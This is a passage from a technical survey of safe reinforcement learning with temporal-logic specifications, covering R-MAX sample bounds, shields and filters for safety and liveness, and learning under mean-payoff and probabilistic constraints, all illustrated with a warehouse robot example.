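| 0.05 | 1,280 |
| 0.01 | 31,985 |
| 0.001 | about 3.2 million |

An error of 0.05 is harmless for the robot. The ramp's true chance of success is 0.3, and an estimate between 0.25 and 0.35 would lead the robot to value the ramp at between 2.04 and 2.66. It would value the wide route against a lingering pedestrian at 0.67 or less, so it would correctly choose the ramp.

The simulation lemma gives a general version of this check. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved it for Markov decision processes in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, and Brafman and Tennenholtz extended it to games. In their version, for a game with |S| states and maximum reward R_max played for T steps, suppose every transition probability in the model is within ε/(|S|·T·R_max) of the true one. Then the expected average reward of any pair of strategies, one for each player, differs by at most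 ε between the model and the true game.

The proof replaces the true probabilities with the model's probabilities one step at a time. If every probability is off by at most e, replacing them at one step changes the probabilities of all paths by at most |S|·e in total, and replacing them at all T steps changes the total by at most |S|·T·e. No path has an average reward above R_max, so the expected reward changes by at most |S|·T·e·R_max.

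Wen adapts the lemma to discounted reward and combines it with Hoeffding's inequality. A pair becomes known after

K = ln(4|A||S|²/δ) / (2e²) trials, where e = ε(1−γ)² / (6·R_max·|S|·T).

Here |A| is the number of actions, and T is log(ε(1−γ)²/(6R_max))/log γ, rounded up. For the robot with γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, T is 83 steps, almost twice the effective horizon of 44. The permitted error e is about 0.0000007, so K is about 11 trillion.

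That is almost ten billion times the 1,280 trials that were enough to choose the ramp. The bound has to hold for every game of this size, so it allows for errors that all push the value in the same direction at every step. It also allows for a total reward of 100, because an untested action gives a reward of 10 in the model each time the agent takes it, whereas the robot's true discounted reward can't exceed 10. This factor of ten multiplies K by about a hundred. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies K by about 160. The bound is polynomial, as a PAC guarantee requires, but it is too large to help anyone decide how long to train a real robot.

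### Exploring or exploiting

The agent doesn't decide when to explore. It always follows the best strategy in its model, and one lemma shows that this strategy either earns nearly as much as possible or leads to new data. The argument has three steps:

1. The model overrates unknown pairs and is accurate about known ones. The best value in the model is therefore at least as high as the best value in the true game, apart from small estimation errors.
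2. Until someone takes an unknown action, the model and the true game behave almost identically. The agent's reward can fall well short of the model's prediction only on runs in which someone takes an unknown action.
3. If the agent earns much less than the best true value, such runs must therefore have a substantial probability.

In Brafman and Tennenholtz's version, either the agent's average reward over T steps is within α of the best possible, or the players try an unknown pair during those steps with probability at least α/R_max.

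Kearns and Singh's earlier algorithm for Markov decision processes, E³, chooses explicitly between exploration and exploitation. It computes one strategy with the highest reward in the known part of the model and another with the best chance of leaving that part. The agent follows the first strategy if it is good enough and the second otherwise. Brafman and Tennenholtz doubted that this would work in a game, because the opponent could stop an exploring agent from reaching unknown states.

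An opponent can block R-MAX's exploration too, but only by letting the agent receive the reward the model predicts. Suppose the ramp succeeds with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3, which makes it worth about 0.92. The wide route is worth about 1.95 if the pedestrian steps aside and 0.45 if he lingers. The robot already knows the ramp and has often seen him step aside, but it has never seen him linger, so in the model lingering is worth 10 to the robot. An opponent minimizing the robot's reward would therefore step aside, so the robot expects 1.95 from the wide route and takes it.

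If the pedestrian steps aside, the robot earns 1.95, more than twice the 0.92 it could guarantee however he behaves. If he lingers, the robot earns less but observes one trial of lingering. After K such trials, it has learned that the wide route can yield as little as 0.45, and it switches to the ramp.

Wen shows that in each period of T steps, either the agent's expected discounted reward is within ε of the best value or the players take an unknown action with probability at least ε(1−γ)²/(6R_max). For the robot, this probability is about 1 in 6,000. Each pair needs only K trials to become known, so the number of periods with a worse expected reward is limited. With probability at least 1−δ, the agent's strategy is ε-optimal from its current state at all but a polynomial number of steps.

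### Making the near-optimal strategy win

The strategy with the highest value in the model may not win. In the earlier game with q₀ and q₁, it stays in q₁ forever and never returns to the goal. Wen's algorithm prevents this with the same kind of coin toss as *Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Rabin Games with Discounted Reward*. With probability p, the agent may again take any remaining action. Otherwise it may take any action whose estimated value is within ε₁ of the best, because samples can't show which actions are exactly optimal. The algorithm solves this modified game for almost-sure winning, with

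ε₁ = (1−γ)ε/12 and p = (1−γ)³ε/(12R_max).

In the game with q₀ and q₁, if γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, then p is about 0.0000083, so the agent stays in q₁ for about 120,000 steps on average. An agent that knew the game could be just as close to optimal while staying there for about 1,000 steps on average.

The solver always finds a winning strategy in the modified game, even if all the estimated values are wrong. This is because every remaining action still has a positive probability of being allowed, and under a Büchi condition any memoryless strategy that takes all the remaining actions with positive probability wins. The agent can therefore act safely at the start, when it has no data, by picking among the remaining actions at random.

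Picking at random among the remaining actions doesn't work for a rule such as "eventually always charging". Leaving the charger is one of those actions because the robot can always drive back, so a robot that kept trying them all would leave infinitely often and break the rule.

For general Rabin conditions, the solver may also fail to find a memoryless winning strategy in the modified game, and whether it succeeds can depend on which actions have the highest estimated values. Misleading samples could therefore leave the learner without a winning strategy, unless it already has a separate one that doesn't depend on the estimates.

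### What bad luck can spoil

With a Büchi condition and a correct graph, the agent obeys its rule with probability one while it is learning as well as afterwards. Wen proves that each strategy the algorithm uses is almost surely winning in the true game. Her proof considers these strategies one at a time, but an agent that is learning switches between them. A short argument covers the whole run:

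1. The agent takes only actions that cannot lead out of the winning region, so it never breaks the safety part of its rule.
2. It changes its strategy only when a pair becomes known, which happens at most once for each pair. It therefore makes finitely many changes.
3. After the last change, it follows one memoryless winning strategy forever. What happened before doesn't matter to a Büchi condition, so the run visits the goal infinitely often with probability one.

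None of these steps uses the estimated probabilities, and δ doesn't appear in them.

When a pair becomes known, the algorithm gives every possible next state in the graph a count of at least one, even if the agent hasn't seen that outcome. Suppose K is 1,280 and a lingering pedestrian lets the robot through only once in a million attempts. The robot will almost certainly see 1,280 failures and no success. If the model copied these frequencies, a lingering pedestrian would block the wide route forever in the model, and in a warehouse without the ramp the solver would find no winning strategy. With the extra count, the model gives success a probability of 1/1,281. This is far higher than the true probability, but the error is less than 0.001, and the model keeps the correct graph.

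However, bad luck can reduce the reward. Suppose an unusual run of failures leads the robot to estimate the original ramp's chance of success at 0.02 instead of 0.3. It then puts the ramp's value at about 0.20 and prefers the wide route. The algorithm never revises the probabilities of a known pair, so the robot keeps almost entirely to the wide route. That route is worth only 0.45 if the pedestrian lingers, while the ramp is worth 2.36. The robot still reaches the dock again and again with probability one. The failure probability δ covers such cases.

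Other mistakes affect the two guarantees differently as well:

| Mistake | Effect on the rule | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The samples are misleading. | none | The agent may prefer a poor action forever. |
| R_max is too low. | none | The agent may ignore a better action that it hasn't tried. |
| The graph lacks a transition to a trap. | The agent may break the rule. | The agent may end up where it can earn nothing. |
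| The graph has a transition that doesn't exist. | The agent may never reach its goal. | The error in the estimates is small, because the model gives the transition a very low probability. |

Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest that an agent without a known R_max could raise its estimate whenever it sees a larger reward, but they say this needs a more careful proof.

### Near-optimal from where the agent stands

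The reward guarantee compares the agent with the best it could do from its current state. Kearns and Singh explain why no stronger guarantee is possible under discounting. Discounting gives the early steps the most weight, so the agent can't make up for early losses. If the reward is a long-run average, it can make up for these "youthful mistakes", because they matter less and less over time.

At γ = 0.9, the first 66 steps determine the robot's total discounted reward, counted from the start, to within 0.01. Learning takes far longer than that, even with only 1,280 trials per pair. The robot may therefore earn almost no discounted reward from the start without violating the PAC guarantee, which applies to discounted reward counted anew from each step.

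Suppose the robot uses ordinary R-MAX and nobody has deleted the short route. The model assigns this route a high value until the robot has tried it K times. With K = 1,280 and a 0.01 risk of falling per trip, the probability that the robot completes all K trials without a fall is about 0.000003. Once it falls into the stairwell, it has only one action left and can't earn any reward. The best possible value there is zero, which the robot achieves at every step from then on. It therefore counts as optimal after the fall, and the number of steps at which it was not near-optimal is finite, as the PAC guarantee requires.

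Brafman and Tennenholtz discuss this problem. An agent without prior knowledge can't know that an action leads from a good state to a poor one until it tries the action, and it can learn to act well only in states that it can visit often enough. They consider their results interesting mainly for games in which every state stays reachable from every other, whatever memoryless strategies the players use. The full warehouse isn't such a game, because no route leads out of the stairwell.

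Deleting the losing actions removes the traps that would make the robot break its rule, but not those that only reduce its reward. Suppose a one-way gate leads from the corridor to an annex with the same layout, including a dock that satisfies the rule. Each arrival there earns a reward of 0.1 instead of 1. The gate doesn't lead out of the winning region, so the robot may use it, and eventually will, because the model assigns high values to untested actions. The best value the robot can achieve then falls permanently from about 2.36 to 0.24. In the annex, it still obeys its rule and soon becomes near-optimal, but only compared with what is achievable there.

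Better exploration can't avoid this loss, because in another warehouse the annex might give ten times as much reward as the main dock, and the robot can find out only by going there. The designer can close the gate if they know about the loss in advance, or add a limit on lost reward to the specification.

### An opponent who holds back

The reward guarantee limits how many poor steps the agent can have, but not when they occur. In the example with the weak ramp, worth 0.92, the pedestrian may step aside on the robot's first million trips by the wide route and then linger on every later trip. The robot's value then drops from 1.95 to 0.45, and it needs K trials of lingering before it switches to the ramp. The poor steps in those trials all fall within the polynomial bound.

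A long period of good results therefore doesn't show that the agent has finished learning. If a designer stops training after the first million trips, the robot keeps taking the wide route almost every time, and a lingering pedestrian can hold it to about 0.45 indefinitely, half of what the ramp would secure.

Brafman and Tennenholtz point out that some pairs may stay unknown forever because of the adversary's choices. The agent may then settle on a strategy that differs from the optimal one but suits the adversary's actual behavior. As long as the adversary keeps behaving this way, the agent earns at least what the optimal strategy guarantees, up to the usual error.

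The robot still obeys its rule, because the graph already shows what a lingering pedestrian can do.

### A test with two post offices

Wen tested the algorithm on a 3-by-3 grid where a robot has to visit two post offices in opposite corners infinitely often. The environment controls a signal light that marks either the upper left four cells or the lower right four as dangerous. The robot earns a reward of 1 for entering the marked area or for moving around it in the right direction, clockwise or counterclockwise depending on the light. It doesn't know these rewards in advance.

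The automaton's four states record whether the robot has just completed a round or, since the last complete round, has visited neither office, only one, or only the other. Only the state for a just-completed round is accepting. The product game has 144 states. Wen used γ = 0.6 and ε = 0.0001, and stopped the program when its model had not changed for 10,000 steps. On average over ten runs, the model last changed after about 30 seconds and the program stopped after about 58.

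The learned strategy was ε-optimal in every state the robot could reach from the initial states. In the other states, it could be much worse than optimal, because the robot had never visited them.

Each action in this experiment had only one outcome, so every pair became known after a single trial. The winning region was the whole game, so there were no losing actions to delete. The experiment shows that the algorithm can learn rewards and combine them with a Büchi condition, but it doesn't test how well the algorithm estimates probabilities or how many trials that takes.

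The learned strategy also visits the post offices very rarely, with almost two million moves between visits on average. Both offices lie outside the areas that the robot patrols for reward, so it goes to one only when it departs from its preferred moves. By the algorithm's formula, p is about 0.0000005 with these settings, so the robot takes its second choice about once in 1.9 million moves. It still visits both offices infinitely often with probability one, as the rule requires, but a designer who wants the mail sooner has to add a deadline.

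The algorithm must also store its model. Bozkurt and colleagues criticize model-based methods such as this one because storing the game's transitions takes a lot of memory when actions can lead to many different states. Their method stores no such model and needs no graph, but it gives up the guarantee that the agent obeys its rule while it learns.

Wen's algorithm counts trials in the product game, so it keeps separate counts for each automaton state. In the post office example, the robot has to repeat its trials of a move from a given cell for every automaton state in which it reaches that cell. The automaton does not affect a move's probabilities or rewards, so pooling these counts would save trials without weakening either guarantee.

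## Exploration under requirements that must be met infinitely often

A safety requirement only forbids things. Once the warehouse robot has ruled out the short route, it can't end up in the stairwell, so any learning algorithm may choose among the remaining actions. A liveness requirement also demands that something keep happening, and the robot can fail to meet this demand without ever taking a forbidden action.

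### Filters for safety

Wen and colleagues split correct-by-synthesis learning into two stages. First, a program computes a permissive strategy without using the rewards. This strategy gives the agent a set of allowed actions at each point instead of a single action. The specification must hold whichever allowed actions the agent picks, and the permissive strategy must include every memoryless winning strategy. Then the agent learns the rewards by playing, but takes only allowed actions. The games have no chance moves, so winning means winning surely.

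A permissive strategy is maximally permissive if it includes every winning strategy. For a safety requirement, such a strategy always exists, because we can allow exactly those actions that can't lead out of the winning region. With this strategy as the filter, the agent can't break the specification while it learns, and the winning strategy with the highest reward remains available. The second stage can therefore use any learning algorithm that finds an optimal strategy for the filtered game. Wen and colleagues chose maximin-Q learning, which estimates each action's value against a worst-case opponent.

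The method was tested on the grid game with two robots, this time with avoiding collisions as the only requirement. On a 4-by-4 grid with γ = 0.9, the learned values converged to the optimal values of 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29, depending on how soon the robot could reach a diagonal position. On a 10-by-10 grid, computing the filter took 5 minutes and learning took about 13.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls such a filter a shield. It can list the safe actions before the learner chooses, or check each choice and replace only those that would violate the specification. A designer can build the shield from the specification and an abstract model of the environment without knowing how the learner works, so the learner may be a neural network or a simple table of values. In the experiments, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded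 ones, and in most cases the shield improved learning, probably because shielded agents spend no time on runs that end in failure.

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback is that someone has to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. For the warehouse robot, this means knowing which routes can end in the stairwell.

### Why a filter cannot enforce liveness

Suppose the robot can also wait in the corridor. Waiting keeps the robot in its winning region, so a safety filter allows waiting at every step. If the robot always waits, it takes only allowed actions but never reaches the dock again.

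Any filter for this rule must either allow some losing run or exclude some winning strategies. Suppose a filter allows every winning strategy. The robot can win by waiting any finite number of times and then driving on as usual, so after any number of waits, the filter must allow one more. It therefore allows the robot to wait forever, which loses.

This conflict is absent for "reactive safety" properties, which amount to safety requirements once we take into account how the agent and the environment interact. Wen and colleagues cite a result that maximally permissive strategies exist exactly for these properties. Similarly, the robot in the original warehouse can't wait, and every route left after the deletion reaches the dock with positive probability, so avoiding the stairwell is enough to win almost surely.

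Learning makes the problem worse when the reward favors delay. In the earlier game with q₀ and q₁, the agent earns 1 for each step in q₁ and must return to q₀ infinitely often. A safety filter allows the agent either to stay in q₁ or to return to q₀, and a learner that maximizes reward converges to staying. Random exploration can keep the agent returning, but only if it doesn't decrease too quickly, just as the chances of success of the robot with worn wheels must not decrease too quickly.

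A stricter filter can exclude the losing runs, but it may also exclude high-reward ones. In the game with q₀ and q₁, the only deterministic memoryless winning strategy is to return at once. A filter that allows only this strategy counts as permissive under the definition used by Wen and colleagues, but the agent then receives no reward. The supremum over winning strategies is 10 at γ = 0.9. On the 3-by-3 grid where the robot has to keep visiting one of two corners, their memoryless permissive strategy led to a discounted reward of 5.74, while even the shortest of the deadlines described earlier gave 8.09. A longer deadline allows more winning strategies, but no finite deadline allows all of them.

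### Shields that count

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, build a shield for all omega-regular specifications by changing the probabilities of actions instead of only allowing or forbidding them. The shield works on a policy, another word for a strategy, that a learner has already trained and that picks its actions at random. From the transition graph, a program computes three lists:

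- unsafe actions, which the agent must never take;
- co-live actions, which it may take only finitely often;
- live groups, which are sets of actions with the following condition: if the agent keeps visiting the states where these actions are available, it must keep taking at least one of them.

While the agent runs, the shield sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero. Each time the agent takes a co-live action, the shield lowers that action's probability by a fixed amount called the enforcement parameter. Each time the agent passes through a live group's states without taking one of the group's actions, the shield raises the probabilities of those actions by the same amount. This accumulated increase resets to zero once the agent takes one of them. The shield then rescales the probabilities to add up to one and drops any action whose probability is below a small threshold. An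 operator can change the enforcement parameter at any time.

In the game with q₀ and q₁, returning from q₁ forms a live group. If the trained policy almost always stays in q₁, the agent stays for about 13 steps on average before it returns with an enforcement parameter of 0.01, and about 126 steps with 0.0001. With the smaller parameter and γ = 0.9, its value from q₁ is about 9.91, compared with about 9.27 for a memoryless agent with the same average stay.

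The same shield handles the task "eventually always charging", where leaving the charger is a co-live action. If the trained policy leaves half the time and the enforcement parameter is 0.01, the probability of leaving reaches zero after at most 50 departures.

Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy satisfies the specification from every state of the winning region. It does so surely if the program that computes the lists treats random transitions as an opponent's moves, and almost surely if it treats them as random. Neither version needs the transition probabilities.

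They tested the shield on 383 random grids between 5 and 13 cells wide. In each, a robot first learned to maximize its average reward while ignoring a set of goal cells, then had to visit those cells again and again. For comparison, they also had the robot make extra random moves without a shield. Over runs of 100,000 steps, the shielded robot visited the goal cells much more often while earning a similar average reward. With random moves, visits stayed very low because the robot reached the goal only by accident. The team couldn't compare its shield with the closest existing ones because the tools for those weren't accessible.

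The liveness shield is applied after training, so it doesn't protect an agent that is still learning. Anand and colleagues suggest using an ordinary safety shield during training to keep the agent inside the winning region. The liveness shield can then take over at deployment. This is enough if training ends, because nothing the agent does in a finite time inside the region prevents it from satisfying the specification later.

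*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, 2025) addresses wrong assumptions about the environment. It uses GR(1), a fragment of LTL whose formulas require the agent to meet its goals if the environment meets certain assumptions. For example, a formula might require the robot to reach the dock infinitely often provided that the pedestrian steps aside infinitely often. When the environment violates an assumption, the method rewrites the specification, weakening the goals as little as possible. In two case studies, a mine pump and the Atari game Seaquest, agents with this shield earned near-optimal rewards and complied perfectly with the specification.

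Perfect compliance is less meaningful here than with a fixed specification, because the shield may have weakened the goals. The method must also detect violations from a finite record, which cannot show that a pedestrian will never step aside again.

### Interleaving learning and goal visits

An agent without a trained policy has to explore, collect reward and satisfy its specification in a single run. *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints*, by Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin, shows how to do this in a Markov decision process, which has no opponent. The agent knows the transition graph and p_min, and it sees the reward, between 0 and 1, of each transition it takes. It has to satisfy a parity condition while maximizing its mean payoff.

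In one of their examples, the agent chooses again and again between two actions, a and b. Each pays off with its own unknown probability. The agent must also visit a goal state infinitely often. Action a leads there from time to time, so always playing a satisfies the condition with probability one, but always playing b doesn't. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. Try both actions n times, where n is large enough to bring both estimates within a chosen tolerance of the true probabilities with probability at least 1−δ.
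2. If a seems to pay at least as well as b, play a forever.
3. If b seems to pay better, play b for K steps, then a once, and repeat this cycle forever.

Suppose action b gives an average reward of 0.6 per step and action a gives 0.4. Repeatedly playing b for K steps and then a once gives a mean payoff of 0.6 − 0.2/(K+1), which is within 0.01 of the best when K = 19. The agent still plays a infinitely often, so it reaches the goal infinitely often with probability one. If it chooses a forever because of misleading samples, its mean payoff is 0.2 below the best, but it still reaches the goal infinitely often.

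This strategy has finite memory, because it stops learning and repeats a cycle of fixed length. With infinite memory, the agent can reach the optimal mean payoff exactly by learning forever. It alternates between exploring at random and following the best strategy for its current model, and both phases get longer. Suppose, for example, that in round i it explores for 100i steps and then exploits for 100i² steps. Exploration takes up 12.5 percent of the first ten rounds, 1.5 percent of the first hundred and 0.15 percent of the first thousand.

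Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin choose the phase lengths more carefully. Each exploitation phase has to be long enough to make up for earlier poor payoffs, for the time the strategy takes to settle into its long-run average, and for the next exploration phase. They also make the probability that round i fails at most 2⁻ⁱ. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many rounds fail, and the mean payoff reaches the optimum.

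Exploration can also satisfy the parity condition. An end component is good if the smallest priority among its states is even, so an agent that visits every state of such a component infinitely often satisfies the condition. If each exploration phase has at least as many steps as the component has states, then in every round the agent has a fixed positive chance of visiting the state with the smallest priority. It therefore visits that state infinitely often with probability one.

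### Satisfying the condition on every run

Random exploration can't make the parity condition hold surely, because an endless series of unlucky outcomes is possible. In a second example from Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin, the agent again chooses between a and b. Playing a forever satisfies the condition on every run and gives a reward of r₀ per step. Playing b leads at random to one of two states, which we can call "risky" and "clearing". To satisfy the condition, an agent that visits the risky state infinitely often must also visit the clearing state infinitely often. Action b gives a reward of r₁ with an unknown probability x, so the agent compares r₀ with x · r₁.

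The agent first estimates x, r₀ and r₁. If *a* seems better, it plays *a* forever. If *b* seems better, it plays *b* in longer and longer batches and checks after each one whether it has visited the clearing state. If it hasn't, it plays *a* forever.

The condition holds on every run of this strategy because the agent either visits the clearing state in every batch, and so infinitely often, or eventually switches permanently to *a*.

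The batches have to grow, or the agent will almost surely give up. Suppose each b leads to the clearing state with probability one half. If every batch has ten steps, each batch misses that state with probability 1/1,024, so the agent eventually gives up with probability one. If instead batch i has 10 + i steps, the agent gives up with probability at most 2⁻¹¹ + 2⁻¹² + …, which is less than 0.001. The agent needs infinite memory to track the growing length.

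The agent doesn't know how likely b is to reach the clearing state, so it must rely on p_min. In a component with |Q| states and |A| actions, a random exploration of |Q| steps reaches any given state with probability at least (p_min/|A|)^|Q|. For three states, two actions and p_min = 0.05, this bound is 1/64,000. To halve the guaranteed bound on the probability of giving up, the agent must add about 44,000 explorations to a batch.

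### What each guarantee allows

The table shows what Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin prove for a Markov decision process that consists of a single end component. They assume that the agent can satisfy the parity condition in the required sense from every state.

| Parity condition holds | End component | Memory | Mean payoff | Probability of this payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no condition | any | finite | ε-optimal | at least 1−δ |
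| no condition | any | infinite | optimal | 1 |
| almost surely | good | finite | ε-optimal | at least 1−δ |
| almost surely | good | infinite | optimal | 1 |
| almost surely | any | finite | ε-optimal | at least 1−δ |
| surely | good | infinite | optimal | at least 1−δ |
| surely | any | infinite | ε-optimal | at least 1−δ |

In a good component, "optimal" means optimal among all strategies, including those that ignore the parity condition. The condition therefore does not lower the optimal value there if it only has to hold almost surely. In other components, "optimal" means optimal among only the strategies that satisfy the condition in the required sense.

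The paper gives an example for each limit in the table to show that no learning strategy can do better in general. In the first example, the agent chooses between actions a and b. With finite memory, it can store only imprecise estimates, so it always has a positive probability of misjudging which action yields more reward.

The second example shows why a sure guarantee lowers the probability of optimal payoff, even in a good component. Suppose action a gives no reward and action b gives some. On a run where b always leads to the risky state, the agent must eventually stop playing b, or it would violate the condition. It stops after finitely many steps, so with positive probability the agent receives no reward from then on.

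The most serious limit arises when the component isn't good, because the agent may then have to stop learning. In the paper's example, a central state q₀ with priority 1 connects two areas. Each area is a good component by itself, but the agent must pass through q₀ to move between them. If it does so infinitely often, the smallest recurring priority is 1, which breaks the condition. The agent therefore has to settle in one area after finitely many comparisons.

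Suppose one area gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 on each trial and the other with probability 0.5. If the agent tries each 100 times, the worse area has the higher average reward about 7 percent of the time. After 1,000 trials of each, this happens about three times in a million. More trials make the mistake rarer but never impossible, and once the agent has settled, it can't keep going back to check indefinitely.

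If both areas have exactly the same payoff, an agent that keeps comparing them until one is clearly better has a positive probability of traveling back and forth forever. To satisfy its condition, the agent must be willing to settle without a clear answer, so it can settle in the wrong area when the payoffs differ very slightly. It can still be nearly optimal with high probability, because the worse area's payoff is only slightly lower in that case, but it can't guarantee the exact optimum with high probability. This remains true even if the agent has infinite memory and only has to satisfy the parity condition almost surely.

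When a process has several end components, the paper's guarantee applies to whichever component the agent ends up in. Given that the run stays in a component where the agent can satisfy the condition, the agent's mean payoff is within ε of the best it could earn there, with probability at least 1−δ. The paper leaves open how the agent should choose among components it hasn't seen, which is the choice the robot faces at the one-way gate to the annex.

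### The number of trials

To choose a near-optimal strategy, the agent needs a sufficiently accurate model. A lemma in *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* says that the best memoryless strategy for the model is ε-optimal in the true process if the two have the same transition graph and every estimated probability is within

η = ε · p_min / (24|Q|)

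of the true one. The rewards in the model may be off by at most ε/4.

With ε = 0.1, p_min = 0.05 and ten states, η is about 0.00002. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a single probability to within η with 95 percent confidence takes about 4.2 billion trials. If there are two actions and all the estimates must hold together with the same confidence, the agent needs about 10 billion trials of each action in each state.

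Reaching the right states takes even longer under the paper's bound, because the agent explores at random. The bound covers the worst case, in which the agent reaches a state only if it picks the right action and gets the least likely outcome ten times in a row. With two actions, the chance of this is 0.025¹⁰, or about one in ten quadrillion. The bound then requires more than 10²⁶ explorations of ten steps each. Real environments are rarely this unfavorable, and R-MAX would seek out untested actions instead of acting at random. But the paper reports no experiments, so it gives no measure of how much less data would be enough in practice.

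Mean payoff needs precise estimates because it can depend on the ratio of two small probabilities. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it runs, breaks down with probability 0.001 per step, and, once broken, returns to work with probability 0.001 per step. It runs half the time, so its mean payoff is 0.5. If the true breakdown probability is 0.002, the mean payoff is 1/3. With γ = 0.9, the same change lowers the discounted reward of a running machine only from about 9.91 to 9.82, because few breakdowns happen within the effective horizon.

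### Delays under mean payoff and discounting

Finite delays don't change the mean payoff, so an agent could spend 10²⁶ steps learning, earn nothing during that time and still have an optimal mean payoff. Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin can therefore guarantee a near-optimal payoff for the whole run, including its learning phase. Under discounting, early losses are permanent, so guarantees of near-optimal reward usually apply only from later states onward.

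Discounted reward counted from the start of a run puts almost no limits on the agent's later behavior. Anand and colleagues point out that this makes discounted policies easy to shield. The operator can start with a very low enforcement parameter and raise it after the early steps, which gives both a high discounted reward and frequent goal visits. With mean payoff, if frequent visits reduce the reward, starting them later does not avoid the loss, because the average depends on the agent's long-run behavior.

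Discounted and average reward also differ when the agent has to go somewhere from which it can't return. Suppose it earns 1 per step in a yard, and a one-way gate leads from there to a dock area where it earns nothing. The rule requires infinitely many visits to the dock, and the agent can satisfy it from both places. If the agent goes through the gate late enough, it loses as little discounted reward as we like, but its average reward falls from 1 to 0 no matter when it goes. Anand and colleagues prove that their shield preserves discounted reward up to ε whenever the agent can satisfy the specification from every state. For average reward, they therefore also require that every state stay reachable from every other. Parity conditions need a further assumption that corresponds roughly to having a good component.

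If every state stays reachable and no finite series of mistakes can break the specification, the agent can learn without knowing the transition graph. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* gives an algorithm for this case that works without building a model of the environment or returning the agent to its starting point during training. Pairing the environment with an automaton can create states that the agent can't leave, so the paper modifies the construction to keep every state reachable. The algorithm converges to a strategy that satisfies the specification with the highest possible probability and, among such strategies, maximizes the mean payoff. But convergence alone doesn't show when the agent has learned enough. The warehouse with the stairwell doesn't meet these conditions, because a fall there is permanent.

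## Shields built from estimated probabilities

Some tasks have no almost-surely winning strategy. For example, if the short route is the only open way to the dock, the robot completes even a single delivery with probability only 0.99. The designer then has to settle for requiring that the agent satisfy its specification with probability at least λ, for some λ below 1. A designer may also accept a small risk to gain more reward.

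Suppose the robot can use the short route and the wide route and must obey its rule with probability at least 0.95. It can take the short route five times and then use only the wide route. It survives the five trips with probability 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951, and after that it wins almost surely. If γ = 0.9 and the pedestrian always lingers, this plan has a value of about 3.49, compared with 0.45 for the wide route alone.

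The plan relies on the risk being 0.01. At a risk of 0.02, the robot would survive five trips with probability only 0.904, which would break its rule. The transition graph is the same in both cases, so the agent needs to know the probabilities, or at least bounds on them.

### What a shield can promise with known probabilities

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies what a shield can achieve when its designer knows every probability. A common design, the δ-shield, blocks an action if it is much riskier than the safest action in the same state, but ignores the risks the agent has already taken. If such a shield tolerated a risk of 0.01 per trip, it would allow the short route on every trip, and the robot would eventually fall with probability one.

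A shield that does add up risks faces another difficulty, because whether an action is acceptable in one state can depend on what the robot would do in another. Suppose a fair coin toss sends the robot to a north or a south landing. On each landing it can take the lift, which is safe, or the stairs, where it certainly falls. The rule allows a fall with probability at most 0.5. A robot that takes the stairs on only one of the landings obeys the rule, but a robot that takes them on both is certain to fall.

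A shield that allows the stairs on both landings permits an unsafe strategy, while one that blocks them on either landing interferes with a safe strategy. Heck and colleagues use a game with this structure to prove that for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a Markov decision process in which no shield can both make every strategy safe and leave every safe strategy unchanged. When the limit is zero, an ordinary safety shield does both. The difference arises because the probability of a fall depends on what the agent would do after each result of the toss, but the shield observes only one result.

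The paper offers three ways to deal with this. An optimistic shield is built on the assumption that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every other branch, so it allows the stairs on both landings. A pessimistic shield is built on the worst case for the other branches, so it allows the stairs on neither landing. A saturated shield is safe, but allowing any further strategy would make it unsafe. One example is a shield that allows only the north stairs. Heck and colleagues use records of an agent's choices to build shields that approach saturation. They add one choice at a time and keep it only if the riskiest strategy still allowed stays within the limit.

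In one test, an agent managing a device's power supply reached a bad state with probability 0.479 when it had no shield, well above the limit of 0.05. An additive δ-shield had no effect. A shield that tolerated no avoidable risk reduced the probability to zero and allowed 77.1 percent of the agent's choices. A shield built during operation kept the probability at 0.047 and allowed 83.9 percent of choices.

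A shield built during operation may change only between episodes, which are finite runs after which the agent starts again. Otherwise, a shield could initially block both staircases and unblock either one as soon as the robot tries it. The robot would then fall in every episode, even though unblocking only one staircase per episode looks acceptable.

### From samples to intervals

A designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities can use an interval Markov decision process, which gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. It is a special case of the robust Markov decision process, in which an adversary picks the probabilities from given sets. A strategy satisfies the requirement in such a model only if it meets the threshold λ whatever probabilities the adversary picks.

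The Clopper–Pearson interval turns counts into such a range. At 95 percent confidence, it leaves out a probability if the observed count, or a more extreme one in the same direction, would have had a chance below 2.5 percent. Suppose the robot tests the short route in a simulator, and exactly one test in a hundred ends in a fall. It then plans as if the risk were at the upper end of the interval:

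| Tests | Falls | 95% interval for the risk | Short trips allowed if λ = 0.95 | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.0003 to 0.0545 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0048 to 0.0183 | 2 | 2.08 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.0081 to 0.0122 | 4 | 3.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.0098 to 0.0102 | 5 | 3.49 |

With few tests, the robot is more cautious than it needs to be, so it loses reward. Allowing a fifth trip takes many tests because five trips are acceptable only if the risk is below about 0.0102.

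When an action has several possible outcomes, their probabilities must add up to one, so they can't all be at the upper ends of their intervals. A program finds the worst combination in two steps:

1. Give each next state the lowest probability in its interval.
2. Hand out the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous next state and filling each interval before moving to the next.

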